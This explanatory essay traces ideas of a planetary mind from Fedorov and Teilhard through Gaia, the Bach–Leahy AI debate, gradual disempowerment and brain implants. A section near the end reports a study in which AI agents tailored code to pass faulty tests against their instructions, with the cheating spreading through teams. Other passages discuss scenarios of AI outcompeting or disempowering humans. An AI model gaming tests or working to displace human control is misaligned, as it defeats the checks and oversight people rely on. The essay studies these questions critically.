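# Will humans and AI merge into a planetary mind, and would that be good?

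## The idea of a thinking planet, from Fedorov to Lovelock

A planetary mind would be a single intelligence with parts all over the Earth. Philosophers, priests and scientists have proposed versions of it for about a century, and recent versions usually include both people and artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known advocate today is Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher. He thinks machines, humans and other life could join into one planet-wide agent, a system that models the future and acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, disputed this in a debate with him in June 2023.

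Whether humans and AI will merge into a planetary mind, and whether that would be good, depends on what "merge" means. Some people mean integration, in which humans go on living as parts of a larger planetary mind, much as cells live in a body. Others mean brain merger, in which implants or other links join individual human brains to AI. Still others mean succession, in which AI takes over from humanity as the leading intelligence, and they call it a merger because the machines would carry on human knowledge. Each could happen without the others. People could have brain implants in a world with no planetary mind, and a planetary mind could form over ordinary phones and cables without anyone having surgery. Succession could happen even if no humans survived.

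"Thinking planet" can mean that the Earth regulates itself, as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, that it processes information, so that signals from one place change what the whole system does, or that it has a mind, with purposes or experiences of its own. Writers on the subject often give evidence for self-regulation and then draw conclusions about a mind. Those conclusions don't follow, because a thermostat regulates temperature without having a mind.

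### Fedorov and the common task

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian who published nothing in his lifetime. After his death, two disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume of his *Philosophy of the Common Task* and gave them away. In *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, the historian Asif Siddiqi (2016) describes the task as bringing back to life everyone who has ever died. Fedorov meant this literally. Dobieszewski points out that he used a separate Russian word for it, to distinguish a raising of the dead that God accomplishes through human work from a resurrection that people wait for.

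The rest of Fedorov's programme followed from the goal of resurrecting the dead. The particles of dead bodies scatter, so people would have to collect them, some from other planets. Fedorov called nature "our enemy" because it kills, so people would have to control first the weather and then the movement of the Earth, which they would steer like a giant spaceship. Since the dead of all past generations would not fit on one planet, the resurrected would have to settle the universe.

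In Fedorov's scheme, only people think, and the Earth is a vehicle and a stock of raw material. Like the later writers, he pictured a united humanity taking conscious charge of a planet, and he saw no need for individuals to dissolve into that whole. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*, his model was the Christian Trinity, three persons with one purpose. But he also wanted an Orthodox autocrat to direct the work, and nobody could decline to join. Siddiqi thinks it is fair to read the common task as totalitarian for that reason.

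Fedorov had some of the ideas of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, before the transhumanists did. *Resurrecting Nikolai Fyodorovich Fyodorov* (Cannon, 2007) reasonably calls him "an historical precursor of Transhumanism". Popular accounts trace the movement directly to him, and New Lines Magazine puts its origin in his bare room. But for most of the twentieth century, there is little evidence that later people got these ideas from him.

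The usual link is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the provincial schoolteacher who worked out the mathematics of rocket flight. New Lines Magazine calls him Fedorov's protégé, and Filosofia's *Cosmism*, an encyclopedia entry by Mikhail Epstein, says he considered himself a disciple. Siddiqi checked the handwritten autobiography. In the published version, Tsiolkovsky "met" Fedorov at a Moscow library as a teenager, but in the pencil original he only noticed one of the library's employees. He never mentioned Fedorov anywhere else in his copious writings, and he credited Jules Verne with turning his mind to space. The two men had similar ideas, and Tsiolkovsky may well have known Fedorov's book by the time he wrote his own philosophy. The documents support little more than that, and the story of a friendship between them is legend.

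The better-documented influence starts late. Siddiqi dates the label "Russian cosmism" to about 1970, and Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, also places its emergence in the 1970s. The philosopher Svetlana Semenova and others then grouped Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and several contemporaries into a single tradition. Western interest came later, and e-flux's *No Man's Space* lists the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, among the transhumanists who took an interest around 2012. By then transhumanism had its own organisations and its own account of its origins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces it through Condorcet, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane and the biologist Julian Huxley, and leaves Fedorov out. Some transhumanists seem to have adopted Fedorov as a forerunner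 after the movement was already established.

### Vernadsky, Teilhard and the noosphere

The idea that thought could become a feature of the planet came from other people. Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945) was a geochemist who, Siddiqi judges, "probably never heard of Fedorov". He studied the combined effect of living things on the Earth's surface. They capture sunlight, move elements around and change the air, so he treated the biosphere, meaning all of them together, as a geological force. With the French thinkers Édouard Le Roy and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, he developed the idea of the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. For Vernadsky, the noosphere was the biosphere after human thought had begun to reshape it. A fertiliser factory, for example, moves nitrogen around the planet as bacteria do, but people designed it. His claim was that knowledge acts on matter at a very large scale,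 which would hold even if the only minds involved were those of individual humans.

Teilhard (1881–1955), a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, wanted much more. He argued that matter arranges itself into ever more complex units, from particles to atoms, molecules, cells and animals with nervous systems. In his view, consciousness grows along with complexity, because everything, however simple, has an inside as well as an outside. In humans consciousness turns back on itself, so that a person knows that he knows things. With that, a new layer spreads over the Earth, which Teilhard called "another membrane" (quoted in Sherman, *An Ever Diverse Pair*). Because the Earth is a sphere, a growing humanity cannot keep spreading outward and has to press together through trade, science and communication. In *The Future of Mankind*, Teilhard called this process planetization.

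In the last step, Teilhard extrapolates that human minds should join into something higher, as atoms and cells once did. In *The Atomism of Spirit* (1941), he had this process culminate in a supreme consciousness, the Omega Point. *The Cosmo-Mystic* explains that he identified it with Christ.

Teilhard insisted that people would remain individuals at the Omega Point. His formula was "union differentiates": cells in a body become more distinct from each other, as nerve, muscle or bone, and people who love each other become more fully themselves. This is the original form of the promise that people can join a larger mind without losing themselves. The cell analogy supports this promise poorly, though. A muscle cell is more specialised than an amoeba but much less free, since it cannot leave and the body routinely kills cells it no longer needs. People could keep more than a specialised function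 at the Omega Point only if Omega is itself personal and unites them through love, as Teilhard believed. That guarantee depends on his theology, so it does not carry over to a planetary mind built of servers.

Biologists had other complaints. Peter Medawar, a Nobel laureate in medicine, wrote a very hostile review of the English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man* for the journal *Mind* in 1961. He objected mainly to Teilhard's vocabulary. In physics, "energy" and "tension" have exact meanings and can be measured. Teilhard used them as metaphors and then reasoned as if they still had the authority of physics. For example, he proposed a "radial energy" that draws matter toward greater complexity, with no way to detect it. Medawar could accept that evolution often produces more highly organised creatures. But it doesn't always do so (plenty of parasites have become simpler), so this tendency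 isn't a law that guarantees humanity will reach Omega.

Teilhard has nonetheless had a lasting influence, and his place in the early history of transhumanism is better attested than Fedorov's. Julian Huxley, whom Bostrom credits with what appears to be the first use of the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to that same English translation. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) traces the word's history back to a French study centre of the 1930s where people discussed some of Teilhard's writings. Bostrom thinks the mystical strand never caught on among transhumanists, but it has elsewhere. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, quoted in Wikipedia's *The Phenomenon of Man* (2019), considers the Omega Point "achievable in the foreseeable future", though he doesn't mention AI there. In *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020), Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian,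 treats AI as a continuation of the evolution Teilhard described. She prefers an AI that ties people into a larger whole to a transhumanism that upgrades them one at a time.

### Gaia: control without a controller

In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Lenton and Latour write in *Gaia 2.0* that the system has done this for some 3.5 billion years "without foresight or planning". Critics asked how that could work, and in 1983 Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered with a toy model called Daisyworld.

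Daisyworld is an imaginary planet with two kinds of daisy. Black daisies reflect a quarter of the sunlight that hits them, white ones three quarters, and bare ground half. Both grow only between about 5 and 40 degrees Celsius, and best at 22.5. The planet's sun slowly brightens. While it is still faint, black daisies do better because they absorb more heat and warm their own patch. As they spread, they darken the planet, which warms it. Later, when the sun is stronger, black daisies overheat and white ones spread, cooling the planet by reflecting light. Without aiming to, the daisies keep the temperature close to their optimum across a wide range of sunlight. Eventually white daisies cover all the ground they can, the sun keeps brightening, all the daisies die and the temperature jumps.

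In theory, then, a planet can regulate itself with nobody in charge, but it is harder to say whether the Earth does. In Daisyworld, the trait that helps a daisy also helps the planet because Watson and Lovelock built the model that way. Natural selection gives no general reason to expect this, since the Earth has never competed with other Earths and left more offspring. Lenton and Latour accept that natural selection explains regulation only over small areas and short times. For the whole planet they propose a cruder mechanism, in which systems that happen to reach a stable arrangement last longer and so have more time to pick up further stabilising features. They expect this process to give mixed results, and it has. Life recycles its materials very efficiently, but the climate has swung in and out of ice ages.

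Their "Gaia 2.0" is what would follow if humans began to regulate the Earth deliberately. They acknowledge that this would be difficult because the outcome depends on who is in control, and in practice many governments and institutions each have some control, with combined effects that are hard to predict.

### Lovelock's machines

Lovelock came to think that humans would not be the ones regulating Earth's climate for long. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that AI would soon give rise to electronic beings that design and improve themselves. He called them cyborgs, although they would have no flesh. They might think ten thousand times faster than people do, and would regard us roughly as we regard plants. Such beings would be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Even so, Lovelock was cheerful about the prospect, because he thought Gaia would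 make humans and machines allies.

The Sun is slowly getting hotter, and life has helped to offset this, chiefly by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air. Electronics can stand more heat than we can, but Lovelock argued that somewhere around 50 degrees Celsius, an ocean world like ours tips into a state that would ruin it for machines too, as water vapour traps yet more heat. He concluded that the machines would need a cool Earth, and because forests, plankton and microbes already help cool it, it would be in the machines' interest to look after organic life.

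This is a weak argument that humans would be safe, because forests and plankton do the cooling, while people have lately been warming the planet. A machine with only this motive would have reason to protect the Amazon but not São Paulo. The motive would also last only as long as organic life was the machines' best means of keeping cool. It would lapse if they could shade the planet with mirrors in orbit, scatter reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, or move somewhere else. Lovelock knew that engineers might cool the Earth directly, and in 2007 he had proposed using pipes in the ocean to help do it. Cyborgs that think ten thousand times faster than he did would presumably find a way too. He expected organic Gaia to die out eventually and did not think the cyborgs would grieve. *Novacene* thus predicts a period of partnership, after which the machines replace organic life.

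### From a regulated planet to a planetary brain

Satellites, sensors and computers make the claim about information easier to defend than it was in Vernadsky's day. Bratton, in *Planetary Sapience*, calls them a "cognitive layer" that the Earth has recently grown. His best example is climate change. We know that the global average temperature is rising only because instruments all over the world feed measurements into models. This is information processing on a planetary scale, though it has not so far amounted to planetary control.

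The astrophysicist Adam Frank, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker took up this gap in 2022. They would call intelligence planetary only if collective knowledge operated at the scale of the whole Earth and fed back into how the Earth's systems work. They listed five properties that such a system should have. It should show new behaviour that its parts do not show alone. Networks should link the parts, and the information in those networks should mean something to the system, as a change in oxygen levels does to living things. The system should adapt, shaping its parts as they shape it. And it should be autopoietic, or self-maintaining, which means that it keeps producing the conditions it needs to survive.

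Today's technosphere, their term for all of humanity's technology and the institutions that run it, fails the last test because it is destabilizing the climate it depends on. They therefore call it immature and rank it below the biosphere that existed before humans, which sustained itself. They cite the treaty response to the hole in the ozone layer as a start. People detected a threat to the whole planet and changed industrial practices in response, although separate governments still made the decisions. Frank and his co-authors also doubt that a benevolent dictator would count, however well the planet did under one, because control would be centralized.

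None of this requires an inner life. "We don't mean consciousness", Frank told WPR in *The new science of 'planetary intelligence'*, though he said the biosphere has "sentience in some sense" because it responds to changing conditions. Under such a loose definition, Daisyworld would also be sentient.

Topher McDougal, a professor of economic development, means consciousness literally. *Could a planet really develop a brain?* (McDougal, 2025), an extract from his book *Gaia Wakes*, describes a brain of chips, cables and data centres that would grow out of AI-enhanced corporations and governments. He bases the idea on four earlier jumps in complexity: simple cells, complex cells, animals with brains, and centralised states. Each time, he argues, successful units preyed on others until they ran short of prey, then settled into cooperation. The resulting collectives were unwieldy, and those that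 developed a central coordinator thrived. A global AI would be the coordinator in the fifth jump.

The pattern is suggestive, but it is much better evidence for coordination than for consciousness. States are the most recent of McDougal's four cases and the closest to what he is predicting, and they have coordinated millions of people for thousands of years without, as far as anyone can tell, becoming conscious. McDougal claims only that a planetary brain is possible and perhaps worth working for, not that it is probable. He expects that humans would play supporting roles in it and be "subordinate to" a higher intelligence with purposes of its own. He leaves open whether we would be part of that brain or would have "worked ourselves out of a job".

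## Joscha Bach's planetary mind and Connor Leahy's objection

### From cells to a planetary mind

Joscha Bach starts from what a mind is, rather than from the history of cells and states as McDougal does. He thinks a mind is software, a pattern of information processing that organises itself and, in humans, runs on a brain, and that similar patterns could run elsewhere. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *AGI24 Keynote (Cyberanimism)* (2024), he wondered whether plants or whole ecosystems might have such programs, much as ancient religions found spirits in them.

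An agent can have more than one body. Cells make up a person, who has plans that no cell has. In 2026 Bach told the podcaster Jim Rutt, in *EP 334 Worldviews*, that people likewise make up families, companies and nation states with purposes of their own. He describes money as a kind of AI that distributes rewards, much as dopamine does in a brain, and so links eight billion people into "a global intelligence".

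Most crowds never become agents, so Bach needs to explain why some groups do. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 083* (2023), he borrowed his explanation from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, whose virtues of faith, love and hope he reads as practical policies. Faith is the willingness to serve the larger agent, love is finding and working with others who serve it, and hope is putting in effort before the larger agent exists and can give anything back. The first employees of a start-up do this when they work long hours together for a company that can't yet pay them properly.

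AI then joins these larger agents and outgrows them. Chips pass signals much faster than neurons do, and Bach, like Lovelock, expects fast enough machines to relate to us roughly as we relate to plants. He thinks that once a machine understands how it works, it can extend itself into anything that computes.

In Bach's account, the machines then merge. In the August 2023 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness, AI & the Future of Humans*, he called a single AI "the natural outcome". Software that can run anywhere isn't kept separate by a body, as animals are, so two mature agents that meet could agree on a way to merge that makes the result "at least as good as the better one of the two". If every pair did this, one agent would remain. It would then meet the minds of all the organisms already on Earth, and Bach told Rutt that "it's probably going to integrate them".

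Bach imagines a person joining through a system so attuned to them that the two share a mental state, which gradually extends beyond the person's body. This would not require scanning the brain neuron by neuron. The system would already have the person's knowledge, and the person would contribute an "aesthetics", a particular way of looking at things. The person could come to identify with Gaia, or with a "hyper Gaia" that combines Gaia with digital life and digital minds. Fridman asked whether Bach would press a button to do this if it meant losing his present identity. Bach said he would, setting aside his responsibilities to his wife, children and friends.

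The merging step is the most doubtful. Two chess programs could merge easily because the same standard of better chess applies to both, but agents with different goals have no shared standard for a better agent, so each would have to give something up and trust the other not to cheat. Bach went on to tell Fridman that there will be agents "in all sorts of substrates", all with their own goals, which is hard to reconcile with a single AI unless they are all parts of it. The rule also gives an AI no reason to include humans. If the merged agent only has to match the better of the two, an AI that is better than a person at everything already meets the standard alone.

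### What Bach promises and what he values

Bach presents integration as a hope. What could happen "if we're lucky", he told Fridman, "is that we get integrated into something larger". He also considers a planetary mind that wakes up "in a very angry mood" and erases everything before starting its own reign. (The rough transcript on The Jim Rutt Show introduces this with "thus", but he almost certainly said "unless", since he goes on to say that people should work to prevent it.)

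Later in 2023, in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, Bach said it was possible but not very likely that humanity would be wiped out by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By default, he said, people will first get "stupid AI" that follows whatever script they give it, even while it makes things worse, so somebody has to build good AI. He thinks this requires research on conscious machines, and he has since founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness to do that research.

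"I don't think that life on earth is about humans", Bach told Fridman. He cares that complexity on Earth resists decay by building things that act and are aware, and he sees humanity as a small, temporary part of this. He is not very hopeful that humans will be around in a million years. From this perspective, preventing AI looks like "a very big sin". Alignment usually means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people want or what is right, and Bach rejects the part about what people want. He would align AGI with the best possible agent, the one that plays "the longest game" by keeping life and consciousness going for as long as possible. Cancer plays a short game, because it usually dies with the body it kills.

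Bach often defends this premise with the story of photosynthesis, which displaced much of the existing life when it appeared but later made animals possible. If the older organisms had been able to ban it, we would not be here. The story is persuasive partly because we descend from the organisms that benefited. The host of The Inside View objected that it leaves out the odds, because microbes facing a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies would have good reason not to go ahead.

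### Why bargaining would not protect people

Bach doesn't expect people to be able to live alongside a planetary mind by trading with it. A made-up example shows why. Two parties have to split 100 units of resources, and each gets what it could have taken without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. If each could take 40 alone, the deal adds 20, so each gets 50. If an AI could take 98 alone and humans could take nothing, the deal adds only 2, so the AI gets 99 and humans get 1.

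Everyone follows the same rule in both cases. Humans do badly because they would have so little without a deal. One unit might still be a comfortable living if the total were enormous, but humans get it only because their cooperation adds something, and they would get nothing once the AI could take all 100 units alone.

Bach told Rutt that if people and AI relate only through coercion and transactions, the AI will probably conclude that it doesn't need us, and it might cover our fields with solar cells. Rutt suggested giving machines a sense of fairness, since even monkeys refuse to work for cucumber when a neighbour gets grapes. Bach replied that ideas of fairness depend on an existing balance of power, and that a mountain lion does not treat a rabbit unfairly by eating it.

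He therefore relies on love, in the sense he takes from Aquinas, where humans and AI would cooperate because they serve the same larger purpose. This is a real alternative to bargaining, since parents don't feed a baby in exchange for anything. But a shared purpose protects only those it requires or includes. Rutt pointed out that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had shared purposes too. When he asked what purpose much more intelligent beings might have that would include us, Bach answered that life's underlying purpose is dealing with entropy, the tendency of ordered things to fall apart. He added that humans serve life on Earth mostly by burning oil, which puts carbon back into the air for new organisms to use. Since a machine could take over that job, people would be safe only if the AI cared about them in particular, and getting it to do so is the alignment problem that Bach hoped to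 avoid.

### The debate of June 2023

Connor Leahy debated Bach on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023). They agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Leahy said it "would be awesome" to live side by side with a beautiful, nice AGI. Both also thought humanity was bad at acting together. Bach compared civilisation to an irresponsible child, and Leahy thought any species that couldn't coordinate would end in ruin.

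They disagreed about what happens if nobody steers AI development. Leahy thought the good outcome was very far from the default. He feared that several superintelligent AIs with more or less random values would coordinate against humanity, which they could do because they would be more coherent than we are. This resembles Bach's merging step, but with the opposite outcome. Bach called global control of AI unrealistic, while Leahy thought regulation was difficult but worth exploring. Leahy has since become firmer. On The Great Simplification (2025), he said that if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, he would expect it to win. He is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI. The Modern CTO Podcast's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* gives his view that the safest path might be to ban superintelligence outright.

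They also disagreed about what is worth saving. Leahy said he didn't care about the unfolding of thermodynamic processes: "I care about my friends and my family". He did not want his mother or Bach to die. Critics of Bach's vision can be harsher and call "integration" a euphemism for replacement. That is unfair to Bach's hopes, since he wants people to go on playing a part, but it is reasonable to worry that he would accept replacement, because a world in which conscious machines had outlived us could still count as a success by his standard.

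### Bach's reply

The host of The Inside View later read Bach a passage from the debate. In it, Leahy grants that it would be good if everyone had an AGI that fully shared human values, but says someone has to work out how to build one, or else "you die, Joscha, you die". Bach answered that he expects to die within about 30 years anyway, and that death is certain without AGI but not with it. He also thinks a lasting personal identity is a fiction that the brain maintains for practical reasons, and that people who give it up lose their fear of death.

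Bach's own account of family life is the best argument against this. He says he can accept his death because his children will carry the family on, but extinction would kill the children too. It matters whether everyone dies at once, even though each person dies eventually, just as murder is wrong even though the victim would have died someday. Losing the fear of death does not make death harmless either. The host asked Bach whether he would let someone kill his dog for ten dollars if the whole family then forgot that the dog had existed. Bach said no, even though nobody would have missed the dog.

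Bach next complained that Leahy treats his preferences as fixed. People can change what they want. For example, a parent who hates going to the dentist learns to want to go because the child needs treatment. This is true, but the parent revises one preference to serve another, the wish for a healthy child. Leahy's wish for his mother to live is more like the wish for the child's health than the dislike of dentists, and Bach gives no deeper wish that would require Leahy to drop it. Treating preferences as adjustable is also dangerous, because a planetary mind could satisfy everyone by changing what they want until they no longer minded what it did to them.

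Bach also accused Leahy of misunderstanding the gap between "is" and "ought". Philosophers have long observed that facts alone don't settle what people should do. The fact that people commit murder, for example, doesn't make murder good. Bach accepts this but denies that a preference alone can justify an action, as in "I steal because I like chocolate". He thinks people have to work out what they ought to do from what is possible and what the consequences would be.

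Facts rule out some goals and reveal the drawbacks of others, but they don't determine which of the remaining goals we should pursue. If two futures are both possible and full of conscious life, and only one of them has humans in it, physics gives us no basis for preferring either. Bach's attachment to complexity is therefore a value he brings to the facts, just as Leahy's attachment to his mother is. Bach's value also gives him reasons for caution, because he wants whatever comes after us to be conscious, and AI might replace people without being conscious. He resists slowing down mainly because he thinks someone will build AGI regardless and doubts that delaying a technology ever improves it.

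### Losing control by joining in

Leahy fears that machines will defeat us. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a fight. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. A government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue and soldiers, and a company that drives away its staff has to close. As AI takes over the work, this dependence disappears, and votes and purchases count for less too. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that this could happen even if no AI ever schemes against us.

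Nobody would have to decide on it either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how firms would hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refused would lose business. When AI sets the pace, managers need more AI to keep up.

Integration itself could cause this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with AI working alone, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If the teams are more efficient, they will win, even if their work reflects human values less and less. Human influence would then shrink even though every human on such a team would be part of a larger intelligence. In *The Emergence of Planetary-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Schneider (2024) describes something similar on a global scale. She thinks many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain network, and that AI services from separate companies could organise themselves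 into larger systems that nobody can see into.

Culture may matter most because, as *Memetic Capture* (2026) rightly argues, culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, and keeps many of them company, they may come to approve of an arrangement they would once have resisted.

Oil states offer a partial test of how people might be treated when their labour isn't needed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) notes that a government living on oil money doesn't depend on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them. A government living on taxes from AI would be in the same position. The paper wrongly counts Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The Saudi state supports its citizens generously but gives them very little say in government.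 People inside a planetary mind could also be comfortable but powerless.

There are good replies to this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and an interruption would give people time to respond. Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Voters could also tax AI while governments still need them, as the token tax paper proposes. Disempowerment is therefore not inevitable, but people would have to act while they still had influence, and competition gives each firm and country a reason to wait for others to act first.

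Bach thinks humanity might at last act coherently if everyone could ask a reliable AI what their choices would do to the planet. But he also compares humanity to swarming locusts, which strip the land because any that held back would lose out to the rest. Accurate forecasts would not remove that pressure, so they help only if people can also make agreements and enforce them.

### What groups of AI agents converge on

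Both Bach's hope and Leahy's fear depend on how AI agents behave together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied one small part of this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Other agents cheated by tailoring their code to pass the faulty test, against their instructions.

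Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 34 per cent of the agents that saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

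Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. No submission carried an "accepted" label this time. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12 per cent.

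These agents did not merge or form a larger agent with purposes of its own, so we can't learn from the study what a planetary mind would value, or whether one will form. They may have copied the cheat because it seemed permitted, or because it was the only code they had seen pass. The habit did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, Bach hopes that agents working together will discover what is best for the whole, but most of these agents adopted whatever passed the test. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat.

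## Joining human brains to AI

Bach thinks on a planetary scale and sees even uploading a mind as a move into a larger substrate. Advocates of brain merger start with the individual, and hope that linking a person's brain to AI will let people keep up with the machines instead of losing to them.

### Kurzweil's forecast

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has the most specific timetable. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, will link the neocortex to computers in the cloud. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain, where we do most of our reasoning. Kurzweil describes it as a hierarchy that runs from simple patterns, such as edges, to abstract ideas, and he expects the cloud to add more levels on top. He also expects AGI by 2029. In a TWiT interview (*Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025),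 he said that by 2045 merging with AI will make us "a million times smarter". He calls this the singularity because we can hardly imagine what it would be like.

Kurzweil gets his dates from the falling price of computing. By his figures, one dollar (adjusted for inflation) bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys half a trillion today. That is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half. Another 20 years at this pace would multiply computing per dollar by roughly 10,000. To reach a millionfold increase, he needs another factor of 100 from better software or more spending, and he does expect software to improve.

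The trend supports Kurzweil's date for AGI much better than his date for the merger. He first predicted AGI by 2029 in 1999, when the expert consensus was that it was closer to a century away, and his date now looks cautious. But the merger also requires getting signals into and out of neurons, which cheaper computing alone does not achieve. Kurzweil told TWiT that the link would need no surgery and nothing to wear. When the host asked how it would happen and when people would get their implants, he answered, "I'm really not sure about that". *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he has since become an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants people to snort nanoparticles that would act as a brain interface.

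### Altman's case for a single team

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks the merger has already begun. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he wrote that phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He thought the merger could go further through electrodes in the brain, or just through close friendship with a chatbot. He still held this view in June 2025, when he wrote in a post quoted by TechRadar that "the merge happens slowly".

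Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario", as Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reports. He argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict. He wanted humans and AI to be one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise, he guessed, humanity might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

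This argument assumes that AI will want to dominate, since otherwise people would have no need to merge with it for safety. But even if AI does want to dominate, connecting it to human brains would not obviously change that. Humans have fought each other for dominance throughout history, so belonging to one species doesn't prevent conflict. A merger could even start a conflict between the people who merged (the AI researcher Hugo de Garis calls them Cyborgs) and everyone who refused or couldn't afford to.

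Truthdig objects that even a successful merger would mean the extinction of our species. This objection is too strong for implants, because a deaf person who gets a cochlear implant is no less human afterwards. It is fairer when applied to Altman's remark that we will design our own descendants, because they might keep very little of us. He has sounded more modest lately. The Nation (2026) contrasts his 2017 post with his May 2026 tweet that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not replace them.

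Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI. The company wants to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with ultrasound, to avoid pushing wires into brain tissue. It announced a long research programme but no product.

### Musk and the slow human

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. He thinks people with phones are already cyborgs of a sort, but slow ones, because we take in a lot through our eyes but send almost everything out through our thumbs and voices. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, he estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day. (A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) He said that for an AI that communicates trillions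 of times faster, talking to a human would be like talking to a tree.

Like Lovelock and Bach, Musk compares humans to plants because we are so slow next to AI, but he concludes that we should speed up. He hopes that if an implant widened the channel between brains and computers, people and AI could live in symbiosis, with AI acting as an extension of what people want.

### What implants can do in late 2026

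An implant could read from the brain, write to it, or carry thoughts between minds. Engineers have made much more progress on some of these than on others.

Neuralink's device reads signals from the brain but does not send any back. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. Vance describes his January 2024 surgery in *The Merge*, a magazine story with the same title as Altman's post. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, software turns the signals into commands.

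Neuralink's brain implant had 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters. By November 2026 it had more than 30, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The US Food and Drug Administration had by then approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Recipients have used the implant to browse the web and play games. Neuralink showed a recipient steering an electric wheelchair in July 2026 and has begun a study of robotic arms, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026).

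Speech has improved fastest. According to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), one Neuralink participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with the system choosing from 125,000 words and getting about one in 17 wrong. Normal conversation runs at roughly 150 words a minute. An implant from a team at the University of California, Davis let a man with ALS speak with 99 per cent accuracy over two years of daily use without researchers present, and he works full time, according to Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. In September 2026 Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, announced that its first participant had talked to her grandchildren on the phone through its implant.

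These systems mostly decode attempts to move or speak, which is a small part of what a brain does. According to *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), by the scanner developer Aleph, 1,000 electrodes can capture no more than 0.001 per cent of the brain. That is enough to control a cursor, but thoughts are spread over much more of the brain. Aleph has used ultrasound to image blood vessels through an intact skull and hopes to track neurons by the blood they draw, but imaging blood vessels is still far from reading thoughts.

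Writing to the brain is less advanced than reading from it, except for cochlear implants, which send signals to the hearing nerve and have given many deaf people usable hearing. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* still lists its vision implant, which would write images into the brain, as an upcoming trial. In November 2026 the company received a patent on a way to both read from and write to the brain. Surgeons would place lab-grown neurons on the brain's surface, and the neurons would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would record their activity, and light would stimulate them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The patent does not show that the method works in people.

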